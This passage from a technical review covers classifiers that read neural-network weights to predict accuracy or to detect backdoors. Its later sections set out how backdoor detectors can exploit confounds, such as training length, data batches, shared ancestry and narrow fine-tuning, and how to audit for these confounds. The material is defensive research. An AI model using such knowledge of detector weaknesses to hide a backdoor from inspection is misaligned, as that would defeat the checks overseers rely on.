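Unterthiner and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They varied the optimiser, learning rate, initialisation, activation function, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the penalty on large weights, and the share of the training images used.

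Every network trained for 86 passes through its data, even if it was learning nothing, so the collection contains many failures. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy is around 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes. The best network for grayscale CIFAR-10 reaches only 56 percent.

The baseline uses the 56 statistics introduced earlier, seven for each of eight blocks of numbers (one block of weights and one of biases for each of four layers). The weights of the second convolutional layer, for example, form a block of 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 numbers, which the baseline reduces to seven statistics.

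The score for each predictor is

R² = 1 − Σ(T_k − P_k)² / Σ(T_k − T̄)²

where T_k is the measured accuracy of network k, P_k is the prediction and T̄ is the average accuracy. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. An R² of 0.984 means that the squared error is 1.6 percent of what it would be with the constant prediction.

### Results for different summaries

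The following results are for grayscale CIFAR-10 and come from gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Input to the predictor | Numbers per network | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.984 |
| Statistics of the first and last layers | 28 | 0.971 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.970 |
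| Weights and biases of the last layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| Norm of each block | 8 | 0.960 |
| Statistics of the last layer | 14 | 0.941 |
| Training hyperparameters | 7 | 0.934 |
| Statistics of the whole network at once | 7 | 0.914 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.015 |

The 56 statistics did better than the 4,970 numbers they were calculated from. The same was true for MNIST (0.993 against 0.988), Fashion MNIST (0.993 against 0.989) and SVHN (0.986 against 0.971). Even eight norms did nearly as well as the full weights, and equally well on SVHN.

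The differences look smaller in percentage points. The errors that Unterthiner and colleagues report imply that accuracy in the CIFAR-10 collection has a standard deviation of about 11.7 points. A typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore about 1.5 points with the 56 statistics, 2.0 with the full weights and 3.4 with the seven global statistics.

A high R² is also easier to reach when a collection contains many failed networks. Suppose half the networks in a collection have an accuracy of exactly 10 percent, and the other half are spread evenly between 20 and 45 percent. A predictor that only identifies which half a network belongs to, and predicts that half's mean accuracy (10 or 32.5 percent), has an R² of 0.83. Some of the success of the seven global statistics may come from separating failed networks from the rest in this way. Predictions from the 56 statistics have an error of 1.5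 points, which is too small to come from sorting the networks into two groups alone.

The relationship between the statistics and accuracy is far from linear. A linear model with its output squashed to between 0 and 1 reached an R² of 0.186 with the seven global statistics and 0.727 with all 56. Anyone who tried only a linear baseline on this collection would greatly underestimate how well the statistics predict accuracy.

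### Why a summary can beat the full weights

The statistics are calculated from the full weights, so they contain no information that the weights lack. They can only make that information easier to use, and Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons why they do.

One is the number of inputs. A learner generally needs more examples to fit a relationship among 4,970 variables than among 56, and here it had only about 15,000 networks to learn from. The other is that percentiles require sorting, which neither of the study's stronger methods could easily learn to do. A decision tree has to test all 2,304 weights in the second convolutional layer to check that none exceeds 0.5, but it needs only one test if the maximum is among its inputs. The trees in this study could make at most 15 tests per prediction, and when the input was the full weight vector, each tree was given only 1 to 10 percent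 of it.

Like the trees, a fully connected network did better with the summary statistics (0.980) than with the full weights (0.954). The arbitrary order of hidden units probably also contributes to this gap, because it affects the full weight vector but not the statistics.

In Hermann and colleagues' terms, summarizing the weights makes a feature more available but not more predictive. A statistics-only baseline receives the statistics already computed, so it measures how predictive they are once computed. A classifier that receives raw weights might easily find a mean or a norm but have trouble computing a percentile, so it might not learn the best rule the baseline can learn.

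The last layer is an exception to the advantage of summaries. Its 170 raw numbers gave an R² of 0.969, compared with 0.941 for its 14 statistics, and the raw numbers also did better on the other three datasets. This may be because the output units, unlike hidden units, have a fixed order, so the position of each bias shows which class it belongs to, information that the statistics discard.

### Traces of the training recipe

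The training hyperparameters alone predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.934 for CIFAR-10. No single setting predicted it well, so the result depends on combinations, such as a particular optimiser with a particular learning rate. Eilertsen and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can recover many of these settings from the weights. A weight classifier could therefore predict accuracy quite well by inferring how a network was trained and outputting the usual accuracy of networks trained that way.

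The statistics outperform the hyperparameters, which suggests that the statistics also contain information about how an individual training run went. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the hyperparameters' R² of 0.934 comes from one learner with about 15,000 examples, and a better learner might do better with the same settings. Adding the hyperparameters to the full weights raised the R² from 0.970 to 0.979, still below the score from the 56 statistics.

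Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind these predictions. Automatic feature ranking was inconclusive, so they inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that accuracy often correlated with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest). They then plotted each network by its bias range in the first and last layers, and coloured the points by accuracy.

In this plot, most networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lie along a line, and they perform much worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp, two optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. The Adam and RMSProp networks form two groups, an accurate one with wide bias ranges in both layers and one near chance level. The largest bias in the last layer is below 0.1 in every near-chance network and above 0.1 in every accurate one.

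Part of the association between bias range and accuracy therefore reflects the choice of optimiser, which would confound a study of what makes networks accurate. But the optimiser can't explain the split among the Adam and RMSProp networks. Unterthiner and colleagues don't settle on a cause or claim that the pattern is particularly significant.

The way biases change in training offers a possible explanation. All biases in the collection start at zero, and with plain SGD a training step changes the last-layer bias for class i by

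Δb_i = η (y_i − ŷ_i)

where η, y_i and ŷ_i have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for a row of weights. If a network ignores the image and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 1/10, then y_i also averages 1/10, and the changes cancel out over many examples. The biases stay near zero. On this account, a narrow bias range is a symptom of having learned nothing from the images.

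By the same argument, the pattern should be different for SVHN, where the largest class makes up about 19 percent of the images. A network that ignores the image can reduce its loss on SVHN by raising the bias of the largest class. A threshold of 0.1 learned on CIFAR-10 might therefore misclassify a failed SVHN network as successful.

### Transfer to other datasets and architectures

Unterthiner and colleagues also took predictors trained on one dataset's networks and tested them, without any adjustment, on another's. Average accuracies differ too much between datasets for the predicted values to be right. For example, most MNIST networks score above 60 percent, but no CIFAR-10 network does. The researchers therefore used Kendall's τ to measure how well the predictors ranked the networks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.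 A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing would score 0.

Between different datasets, τ ranged from 0.60 (trained on SVHN, tested on MNIST) to 0.80 (trained on MNIST, tested on CIFAR-10). If there were no ties, the predictor ordered 80 percent of pairs correctly in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Within a single dataset, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93.

These results show that the relationship between weight statistics and accuracy isn't specific to one set of images. They are weaker evidence that the predictors have learned something about accuracy itself, because all four collections share an architecture and draw their hyperparameters from the same ranges. If networks trained with SGD do badly on every dataset, a predictor that has only learned to recognise SGD will also transfer between datasets.

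Fully connected networks gave similar results. Predictors tested on networks of the same size and dataset as those they were trained on reached a τ of 0.91 to 0.94, and τ fell as the difference in size grew. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 networks with 8 units per hidden layer had a τ of 0.76 on networks with 16 units, 0.65 with 32 and 0.56 with 64. When the dataset changed as well, τ ranged from 0.46 to 0.69.

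A harder test used 216 ResNets, much larger image networks that another research group had trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. The predictor, trained only on the small grayscale CIFAR-10 networks, used the last layer's 14 statistics, because these can be computed for a network of any size. The τ between its predictions and the ResNets' test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three ResNet widths, from narrowest to widest.

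Unterthiner and colleagues describe all these values as significantly above zero. The lowest is less certain, because each width has only 72 networks and the group that trained them used three random seeds per setting. If networks that differ only in their seed are nearly identical, each width has closer to 24 independent cases. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 24 items differs from zero by 0.28 or more about one time in 20.

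The predictions agreed better with the ResNets' accuracy on their training images (τ of 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50) than with their test accuracy. The difference is largest for the widest ResNets, whose training and test accuracies also agree least with each other (τ of 0.64). In the small networks, the two accuracies are almost the same, so a predictor can learn to predict test accuracy there without distinguishing them. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors may use training accuracy as a shortcut for test accuracy. A predictor may therefore have learned a real property of networks, how well they fit their data, that differs from the property it was trained to predict.

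### Local weight distributions

A histogram preserves more of a distribution's shape than seven statistics do. In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) list a network's weights in order of depth and cut the list into 32 equal windows. For each window, they count how many weights fall into each of 32 intervals between −5 and 5. These 1,024 numbers describe how the distribution changes from the first layers to the last, but not the order of the weights within each window. The method works for networks of any size because it doesn't use the boundaries between layers.

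They tested these descriptors on networks with many architectures by training a linear classifier to recognise the dataset, batch size, optimiser, activation function and initialisation. The descriptors did clearly better overall than the alternatives, which included raw weights shortened to the descriptors' length and 16 global statistics. Part of the advantage over the global statistics may come from the use of a linear classifier, since a linear model performed badly with global statistics in the study by Unterthiner and colleagues.

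Eilertsen and colleagues mapped all 13,000 networks by the similarity of their descriptors and found clusters with very different accuracy. Two clusters of mostly inaccurate networks contained only networks with constant initial weights, though other networks initialised this way were in accurate clusters. Here too, a predictor could gain much of its score by detecting the training recipe.

Networks with roughly similar weight distributions could have very different accuracies. In one of the accurate clusters, two networks trained on MNIST had similar descriptors but test accuracies of 99.0 and 19.6 percent. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that good and bad solutions can be close together in weight space. That doesn't quite follow, because the descriptors ignore the positions of the weights, so networks with similar histograms may be far apart in weight space. A nonlinear predictor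 might still find a small difference between the two histograms.

### Comparisons with later weight classifiers

Papers on newer weight classifiers often include a statistics baseline called StatNN. In *Universal Neural Functionals*, StatNN computes the same seven statistics for every weight tensor and passes them to a six-layer fully connected network. The competing classifiers usually receive all the weights and are equivariant to permutations. Reordering a base model's hidden units reorders the classifier's internal features in the same way, so the final prediction doesn't change.

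*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) compares the two approaches on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks of Unterthiner and colleagues. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) compares them on 10,000 recurrent networks trained to complete sums such as "15+20=", reading and writing one character at a time. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) adds two collections of small transformers, one trained on MNIST and one on news articles from AG News. All scores are Kendall's τ.

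| Model collection | Statistics baseline | Best classifier with all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, grayscale CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Convolutional networks, grayscale SVHN | 0.843 | 0.931 |
| Recurrent networks, arithmetic | 0.884 | 0.897 |
| Transformers, MNIST | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Transformers, AG News | 0.841 | 0.914 |

The statistics predict less well than classifiers that read raw weights in all five collections, but in three of them the difference is only 0.013 to 0.030. For the recurrent networks, the classifiers order 94.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for the statistics. Other papers report the same pattern. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) finds that classifiers that read raw weights outperform the statistics on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the new design in *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) outperforms the other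 methods by just 0.007 on convolutional networks.

Classifiers with access to all the weights do better than simple weight statistics on some collections of models but not on others. On convolutional networks with ReLU activations, Tran and colleagues report a score of 0.915 for the statistics and 0.897 for a classifier that treats the base model as a graph. On the MNIST transformers, a plain fully connected network scored 0.866, below the statistics. On AG News, the plain network scored 0.879 and the statistics scored 0.841.

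How much the statistics predict also depends on the learner trained on them. Using gradient boosting on the 56 statistics, Unterthiner and colleagues obtained a τ of 0.93 on grayscale CIFAR-10, almost the same as the best equivariant classifier's 0.934. If the two studies' test sets are comparable, most of the gap in the table for that collection comes from a weaker learner, not from information missing in the statistics. But gradient boosting scored only 0.85 on SVHN, so the large gap there remains.

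Networks that failed to learn could also inflate the baseline's scores in these collections, as they can with R². Tran and colleagues therefore tested the methods on accurate networks alone. For MNIST transformers, the statistics' τ fell from 0.881 on the whole collection to 0.856 on networks with at least 80 percent accuracy. On AG News it fell from 0.841 to 0.812. The statistics therefore do more than separate networks that learned something from networks that didn't.

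### What a small gap means

Two accurate predictors must largely agree, whatever information they use, because both are close to the true values. A small performance gap between the statistics and a full classifier therefore doesn't show that both use the same information. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the typical errors are 0.13 standard deviations with the 56 statistics and 0.17 with the full weights. These errors alone limit the average difference between the two sets of predictions to at most 0.30 standard deviations.

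Comparing the classifier's errors with the baseline's would be more informative, because a classifier that relied on the statistics would tend to misjudge the same networks. Unusual networks might mislead any method, though. Changing the weights and observing the prediction tests the reliance directly, as Unterthiner and colleagues also did.

A large gap is also ambiguous. It shows that the full classifier uses information that the baseline's learner couldn't extract from its statistics, but that information may not be about the base model's behaviour. The equivariant layers in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* combine each weight with the sums of its row, its column and whole layers. A classifier built from them can easily calculate averages for each unit, which are finer than whole-layer averages but still don't measure what the network computes.

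The statistics omit some information that clearly affects accuracy. For example, swapping the weights and biases of two output units makes a network confuse the two classes but leaves all 56 statistics unchanged. The baseline still works because training on correctly labelled images rarely produces such a network.

Predictions from these statistics also depend on trained networks having weights of typical size. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) reports that the statistics baseline's τ fell from 0.915 to 0.516 when networks were rescaled in this way by factors ranging up to 10,000. One of the best equivariant classifiers, which accounts for the reordering of hidden units but not for rescaling, fell from 0.926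 to 0.601, so its predictions also depended on weight size even though it had access to all the weights.

### Learned representations without a statistics baseline

A neural network can also learn to summarize another network's weights. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth proposed such learned summaries in 2021 and called them hyper-representations. An autoencoder compresses a base model's weights into a shorter code and is trained to reconstruct the weights from that code. In *Structure Is Not Enough* (2025), Meynent, Melev and colleagues trained such autoencoders on three collections of 1,200 convolutional networks each. They averaged the codes for the parts of each network into 64 numbers and used a linear model to predict test accuracy from these. The R² was 0.742 for SVHN, 0.890 for CIFAR-10 and 0.957 for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images.

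They report no baseline based on simple weight statistics for these collections, so it is unclear how much the learned code adds beyond means and percentiles. The 0.984 reported by Unterthiner and colleagues isn't a fair comparison because the networks, training settings and type of predictor all differ.

Their reconstructions, however, provide indirect evidence about what predicting accuracy requires. The reconstructed networks often behaved quite differently from the originals, choosing the same class for an average of only 31.9 percent of images on CIFAR-10 and 35.9 percent on EuroSAT. Codes from the same autoencoders still predicted accuracy well, so an autoencoder can produce codes that predict a network's accuracy without being able to reproduce what the network does. The codes may have contained information that the decoder lost.

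The scores were much lower for the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The R² was 0.347 for SVHN, 0.700 for CIFAR-10 and 0.465 for EuroSAT. A successfully trained network usually has high accuracy on both sets of images, so signs of successful training predict the gap less well. The gap may therefore be a better label for testing whether a weight classifier has learned more than how well training went.

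## Shortcuts created by how a model collection is built

A shortcut can enter a model collection before anyone designs a weight classifier, when the builder chooses how to train each network.

### How much of the training set-up remains in the weights

Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 networks in 2020, including 3,000 that shared one fixed architecture. They saved each network at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. They discarded the networks that had failed to learn, then trained classifiers to identify the settings of the rest.

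A deep classifier that received all 92,868 weights of a fixed-architecture network recovered most of these settings. The researchers also trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, on 480 statistics: the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of the weights and of the differences between neighbouring weights, for each type of weight in each layer. This much simpler classifier performed nearly as well as the deep one, especially for the dataset, optimiser and activation function.

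| Setting | Options | Accuracy of guessing | Main evidence used by the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | 20% | Differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters |
| Optimiser | 3 | 33% | Biases of the convolutional layers |
| Activation function | 4 | 25% | Stored averages in the fully connected layers |
| Initialisation | 4 | 25% | Spread over the whole network |

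Logistic regression on such statistics did no better than guessing. But it also draws a linear boundary and could miss a nonlinear shortcut, so one failed baseline is weak evidence that a collection has no shortcut.

Removing the most obvious trace may not help either. In a preliminary experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and normalisation values from the input of classifiers they had already trained. Accuracy hardly changed, so the filters and weight matrices must also have contained most of the information.

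The classifiers in that experiment read only a short stretch of consecutive weights. Given 5,000 weights, about 5 percent of an average network, they recognised initialisation most easily, followed by the activation function and optimiser. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights as that number rose from 100 to 20,000. A classifier could partly infer the size of the convolutional filters from the fully connected layers, which contain no filters.

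### A worked example with training length

Suppose a collection has 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean networks, and 90 percent of the poisoned ones but 10 percent of the clean ones had extra training.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 900 | 100 |
| Shorter training | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that uses only training length, flagging every network with longer training, correctly classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 networks. Its accuracy is 90 percent and its AUC is 0.90. Both figures will be about the same on a randomly chosen test set.

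This classifier gives the same score to all networks of equal training length, so it can't distinguish the poisoned ones from the clean ones. Its accuracy among the 1,000 networks with longer training is still 90 percent, because it labels them all poisoned and 900 of them are. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on poisoned networks and its accuracy on clean ones, is only 50 percent, since it gets all the poisoned networks right and all the clean ones wrong. Its AUC within this group is 0.5.

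Suppose the weights also contain a real trace of the backdoor, which gives the right answer for 80 percent of networks whatever their training length. When the trace and the training length disagree, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, that the training length is right. The most accurate classifier for this collection therefore always follows training length. On a new collection where training length is unrelated to the label, its accuracy falls to 50 percent, although the trace alone would have given 80 percent.

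### Near-copies in the training and test sets

A classifier can also score well by recognising test networks that closely resemble ones in its training set. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, who predicted the generalisation gap of large image networks. Jiang and colleagues trained three networks with different random seeds for each choice of hyperparameters, but didn't keep the three together when they split the networks into training and test sets.

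The variance of the generalisation gap was about 10^-5 among networks that differed only in their seed, compared with 10^-3 across the whole collection. These are standard deviations of about 0.3 and 3.2 percentage points. A predictor could therefore score well without learning anything about why networks generalise, by finding a training network that differs from the test network only in its seed and copying that network's gap. The expected squared error would be 2 × 10^-5, because both networks' gaps vary around the same average, so R² would be about 0.98.

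The classifier would often have a sibling to copy from. If each network has an 80 percent chance of going into the training set, at least one of a test network's two siblings is there 96 percent of the time.

Unterthiner and colleagues call this only a possible shortcut. The variances show that copying would work, but not that the predictors copied. Jiang and colleagues' linear predictor may also have been too inflexible to memorise many separate groups. Its inputs were estimated distances between training examples and the network's decision boundary, not weights, but weights would allow the same shortcut because sibling networks share a training recipe that leaves traces in their weights.

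Unterthiner and colleagues have a similar concern about a 2019 study by Yak and colleagues, who reused hyperparameters on several versions of a synthetic dataset that differed only in the random seed used to generate them. Networks trained on two such versions may be almost as similar as networks that differ only in their own seed.

### A trend that reverses within groups

In the training-length example, the shortcut stops working once training length is held constant. A statistic can also be misleading because its relationship with the label reverses when another variable is held constant, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this effect in about 150 image networks from a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation. Networks in each group had the same depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout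 and weight decay.

Martin and Mahoney compared two measures of the weight matrices, one of scale and one of shape, each averaged over the layers. The scale measure is the logarithm of a matrix's squared spectral norm (the spectral norm is the largest singular value). The shape measure is an exponent, α, that describes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, where W is a weight matrix with N rows. In well-trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues falls off roughly as λ^(−α), so a smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are relatively more common.

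For the 54 networks trained on house numbers, more accurate networks had larger norms and smaller α within each group of networks with the same depth. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, both trends reversed.

In an invented example, two shallow networks have log norms of 2.0 and 2.2 and accuracies of 80 and 82 percent, while two deep networks have log norms of 1.0 and 1.2 and accuracies of 90 and 92 percent. The rule that a smaller norm means a better network correctly ranks all four pairs of one shallow and one deep network, but it is wrong about both pairs of equal depth. Someone who used the rule to choose between the dropout rates of the two deep networks would choose the worse one.

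The evidence is limited because the groups were small and some of the trend lines fitted poorly. The paradox didn't appear in the 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the pooled trends agreed with those within groups. Martin and Mahoney also developed the theory that predicts a smaller α in better networks, and the results within groups support it. Even so, the reversal shows that a pooled score can hide the trend among networks of the same depth.

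Unterthiner and colleagues suspected that their predictors were using training accuracy as a stand-in for test accuracy. But in most of the contest's CIFAR-10 groups, networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. A predictor that had learned to detect a good fit to the training data would tend to rank those networks in the wrong order.

### Clean and backdoored networks from separate batches

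Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, describes a collection of small recurrent networks that volunteers trained on their home computers. Each network has 4,364 weights and imitates one of five simple machines that turn a sequence of commands into output signals. Half of the 82,000 networks are clean, and the other half imitate modified versions of these machines that invert their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands, which acts as a backdoor trigger.

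When Clemens plotted the weights in two dimensions without using the labels, clean and backdoored networks formed separate clusters for four of the five machines. He then trained six standard classifiers for each machine on 800 networks of each kind and tested them on 200.

| Machine | Best of six classifiers | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| SingleDirect | 100% | 100% |
| EightBit | 99% | 99% |
| SimpleXOR | 99% | 99% |
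| Parity | 71% | 61% |
| SingleInvert | 55% | 55% |

Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each weight separately, so it can't work out a network's output. If the networks started from independent random weights, their hidden units were also in arbitrary order, so for most weights the classifier could detect only a difference in distribution. Its near-perfect results on three machines therefore probably came from simple weight statistics, which could be symptoms of the backdoor or confounds.

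Clemens used the same architecture and general procedure for clean and backdoored networks, but some differences remained. For each machine, the volunteers training clean networks all downloaded the same file of random sequences, and those training the backdoored version downloaded another. A classifier might therefore recognise which file a network was trained on without detecting anything specific to the trigger. Training continued until the validation error fell below a fixed threshold, and a machine with a backdoor may take longer to learn. The server also tested backdoored networks on an extra set of sequences containing the trigger.

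The clean and backdoored halves of the collection were produced over overlapping periods, but not at the same pace. According to MLC@Home (2020), the volunteer project that trained the networks, both sets were in progress in September 2020. Another MLC@Home notice, issued while the project was introducing new software, describes a plan to finish the clean networks and then switch to the backdoored ones. MLC@Home (2022) reports that the last backdoored networks did not arrive until April 2022. Changes made after Clemens published his results in April 2021 can't explain those results, but they could affect anyone who uses the complete collection. The volunteers' hardware also varied, and MLC@Home (2021) lists as an open question whether networks trained on ordinary processors differ from those trained on graphics cards.

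The SingleInvert networks provide some evidence against a general batch effect. They too had separate data files for clean and backdoored networks, but no classifier could reliably tell the two apart. The best of six attempts scored 55 percent on 400 test networks, which is two standard errors above guessing. If a software change had affected all the networks in the same way, a classifier should have detected it here too. This result doesn't rule out an effect from differences in training length, because the backdoor may have made some machines harder to learn than others.

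### Shared ancestry

Many networks start from the weights of a reference model. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, call the models that descend from one ancestor a model tree. To test how much these trees matter, they used small image networks, each trained to recognise 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. They used a linear classifier to predict, from each network's weights, which 25 classes it had learned.

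One population of 500 networks started from separate random weights. A second population of 500 started from a single reference model, which had been trained for only one epoch on data that included none of the 50 classes. The weight classifier's accuracy was 0.502 on the first population, where guessing would give 0.5, and 0.844 on the second.

The weights of a trained network are W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is its starting point and Δ is the change during training. A linear classifier with coefficients c computes

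c · W₀ + c · Δ

If all the networks have the same starting point, c · W₀ is a constant and only the changes, Δ, affect the ranking. If each network has a different starting point, c · W₀ varies randomly and can hide the effect of training. But if a collection has two reference models and most of the poisoned networks start from one of them, c · W₀ alone can predict the label.

Horwitz and colleagues didn't test a collection like that, but their results show that ancestry is very easy to read from a model's weights. In the supplement to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, they grouped models by the distance between their weights in a single layer, and this placed every model in the correct tree.

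Mixing trees also made the intended task harder. A linear classifier trained on 350 models from one tree had an accuracy of 0.844 on that tree. Adding 350 models from a second tree to its training set lowered its accuracy to 0.752, and with models from four trees it was 0.724. A classifier that works well within one tree may therefore depend on the shared starting point, even if ancestry isn't a confound.

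Collections downloaded from public repositories are likely to contain many related models. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face and found that 20 family trees accounted for half of them. These figures rely on what uploaders reported about their models' origins, and many uploaders didn't report this.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To study an unwanted behaviour in language models, researchers often create it by fine-tuning a model on a small, uniform set of texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 such models, each with 1 to 32 billion weights. They include models trained on false facts, bad medical advice and a game in which the model must hide a word.

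The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first few tokens. When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes wrote about baking in reply to an unrelated request. A language-model agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models.

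The researchers suspect that the models overfit to an idea that all the fine-tuning texts share. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour in broader training.

These traces are in the models' activity, and the study doesn't show that a weight classifier could find them. But the fine-tuned model differs from the original only in its weights, so the traces must come from the weight changes. If a collection's poisoned models had narrow fine-tuning and its clean models had broad fine-tuning or none, a classifier might learn to detect narrowness, and would then flag a harmless model fine-tuned on recipes.

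### Auditing a collection

An easy way to look for confounds is to predict the label from the training records alone, without the weights. In the training-length example, this gives an AUC of 0.90. The MLDS records include the type of computer and the number of passes through the training data, so anyone could run this check on MLDS. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the recorded settings are not confounds, but unrecorded settings could still be.

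When a collection is split into training and test sets, snapshots of one run, runs that differ only in their seed, and models with the same ancestor should stay in the same set. Eilertsen and colleagues split their collection by network, so all 20 snapshots of a run were in the same set. Where ancestry is undocumented, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) presents a method for reconstructing it without labels or data.

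A classifier can fail on new ancestors without having used a shortcut. Horwitz and colleagues' linear classifier scored 0.502 on unrelated networks even though nothing in the design linked starting weights to the labels. If all the clean models share one ancestor and all the poisoned models share another, no split can separate ancestry from the label.

The most reliable remedy is to match the training settings of clean and poisoned networks when building the collection. For each randomly chosen set of settings, the builder trains one clean and one poisoned network from the same starting weights, with the same software. If the models are fine-tuned, the clean one should get the same amount of training, on data that is equally narrow but harmless.

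Even if the clean and poisoned networks start with matched settings, the match can be lost when the builder discards networks that failed to train. Eilertsen and colleagues found that networks combining constant initialisation with sigmoid activation failed especially often. If poisoning made such failures more common, fewer of the surviving poisoned networks than clean ones would have those settings. Stopping training at a fixed error threshold causes a similar problem, because a network that takes longer to learn the trigger also receives more training. Stopping every run after the same number of steps removes that difference but may leave the clean and poisoned networks with different errors, so it is worth testing the classifier on collections built each way.

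Users of an existing collection can still run a stratified evaluation, which compares only networks with the same settings. The training-length example has a million pairs of one poisoned and one clean network, but the two networks have equal training lengths in only 180,000 of those pairs. The classifier that detects training length ranks 810,000 of the other 820,000 pairs correctly, which is why its AUC for the whole collection is so high.

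This becomes impractical when many settings vary. Three optimisers, four activation functions and four initialisation schemes make 48 combinations. The fixed-architecture set from Eilertsen and colleagues has 880 test networks, which would average only about 18 per combination. In a collection of matched pairs, it is enough to count the pairs in which the poisoned network scores higher.

When researchers can't eliminate a difference between the clean and backdoored networks, such as the separate data files in MLDS, they can compare two clean batches. They could generate a second file of ordinary random sequences for the same machine, train another thousand clean networks on it, and test whether a classifier can distinguish them from the first thousand. If it can do so almost perfectly, its accuracy on clean and backdoored networks is weak evidence that it detects backdoors.

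## How a perturbation can separate function from statistics

Training changes a network's function and its weight statistics together. An experimenter can separate them by editing a base model in two ways. One edit changes the function but keeps the statistics, and the other does the reverse. The experimenter keeps the weight classifier fixed and compares its output before and after each edit.

| Edit to the base model | Output if the classifier uses only the function | Output if it uses only weight-distribution statistics |
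|---|---|---|
| Function changes, statistics stay the same | Follows the new function | Stays the same |
| Function stays the same, statistics change | Stays the same | Changes, if it uses a statistic that the edit altered |
| Hidden units trade places with all their weights | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The function-preserving permutation in the bottom row can show that a classifier depends on the positions of individual numbers, but it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

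Both the function-preserving edit and the function-changing edit are necessary. A classifier that scrambles the weights into an arbitrary number looks sensitive to behaviour, because its output changes whenever the base model's function changes. Only the function-preserving edit reveals that its output also changes when the function stays the same. The function-changing edit is needed to catch a classifier that always gives the same answer, whatever the base model does.

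### A network with two hidden units

The network f(x) = relu(x₁) − relu(x₂), where relu replaces negative values with 0, is small enough to check by hand. Its first-layer weight matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), one per hidden unit, and its output weights are (1, −1). For the input (2, 1), the hidden units produce 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

Swapping the two rows together with the two output weights leaves f unchanged, but swapping only the rows is a function-breaking permutation. The unit that reads x₂ then has output weight 1 and the unit that reads x₁ has −1, so the network computes relu(x₂) − relu(x₁) = −f(x). Its output for (2, 1) is −1.

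The matrix still contains two ones and two zeros, each row has a norm of 1, and both singular values are 1. Every weight-distribution statistic is the same for f and −f. The exponent α that Martin and Mahoney calculate is also the same, because it depends only on the singular values.

Suppose a weight classifier has to predict whether a network's output for (2, 1) is positive. The correct answer is yes for f and no for −f. A classifier that uses only the statistics must give both networks the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right and would score 50 percent on a test set of such pairs.

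The opposite edit multiplies the first row of W by 10 and its output weight by 0.1. Since relu(10z) = 10 relu(z), the two factors cancel, and the network still computes f. But the norm of the first layer rises from √2 ≈ 1.41 to √101 ≈ 10.05. A classifier that relies on this norm may change its prediction, while one that uses only the function will not. The edit doesn't work for networks with a tanh activation, because tanh(10z) is not 10 tanh(z).

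### What a permutation leaves intact

If a classifier's output survives a function-breaking permutation, it may still be using more than the distribution of values. The permutation replaces W with PW, where P is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying P by its transpose gives the identity matrix, so

(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the sum, over all hidden units, of the unit's weight on input i times its weight on input j. The diagonal entries are the total squared weight on each input. Permuting the rows of W only reorders the terms in these sums, so it preserves which inputs the layer uses, how strongly it uses them, and which inputs it uses together.

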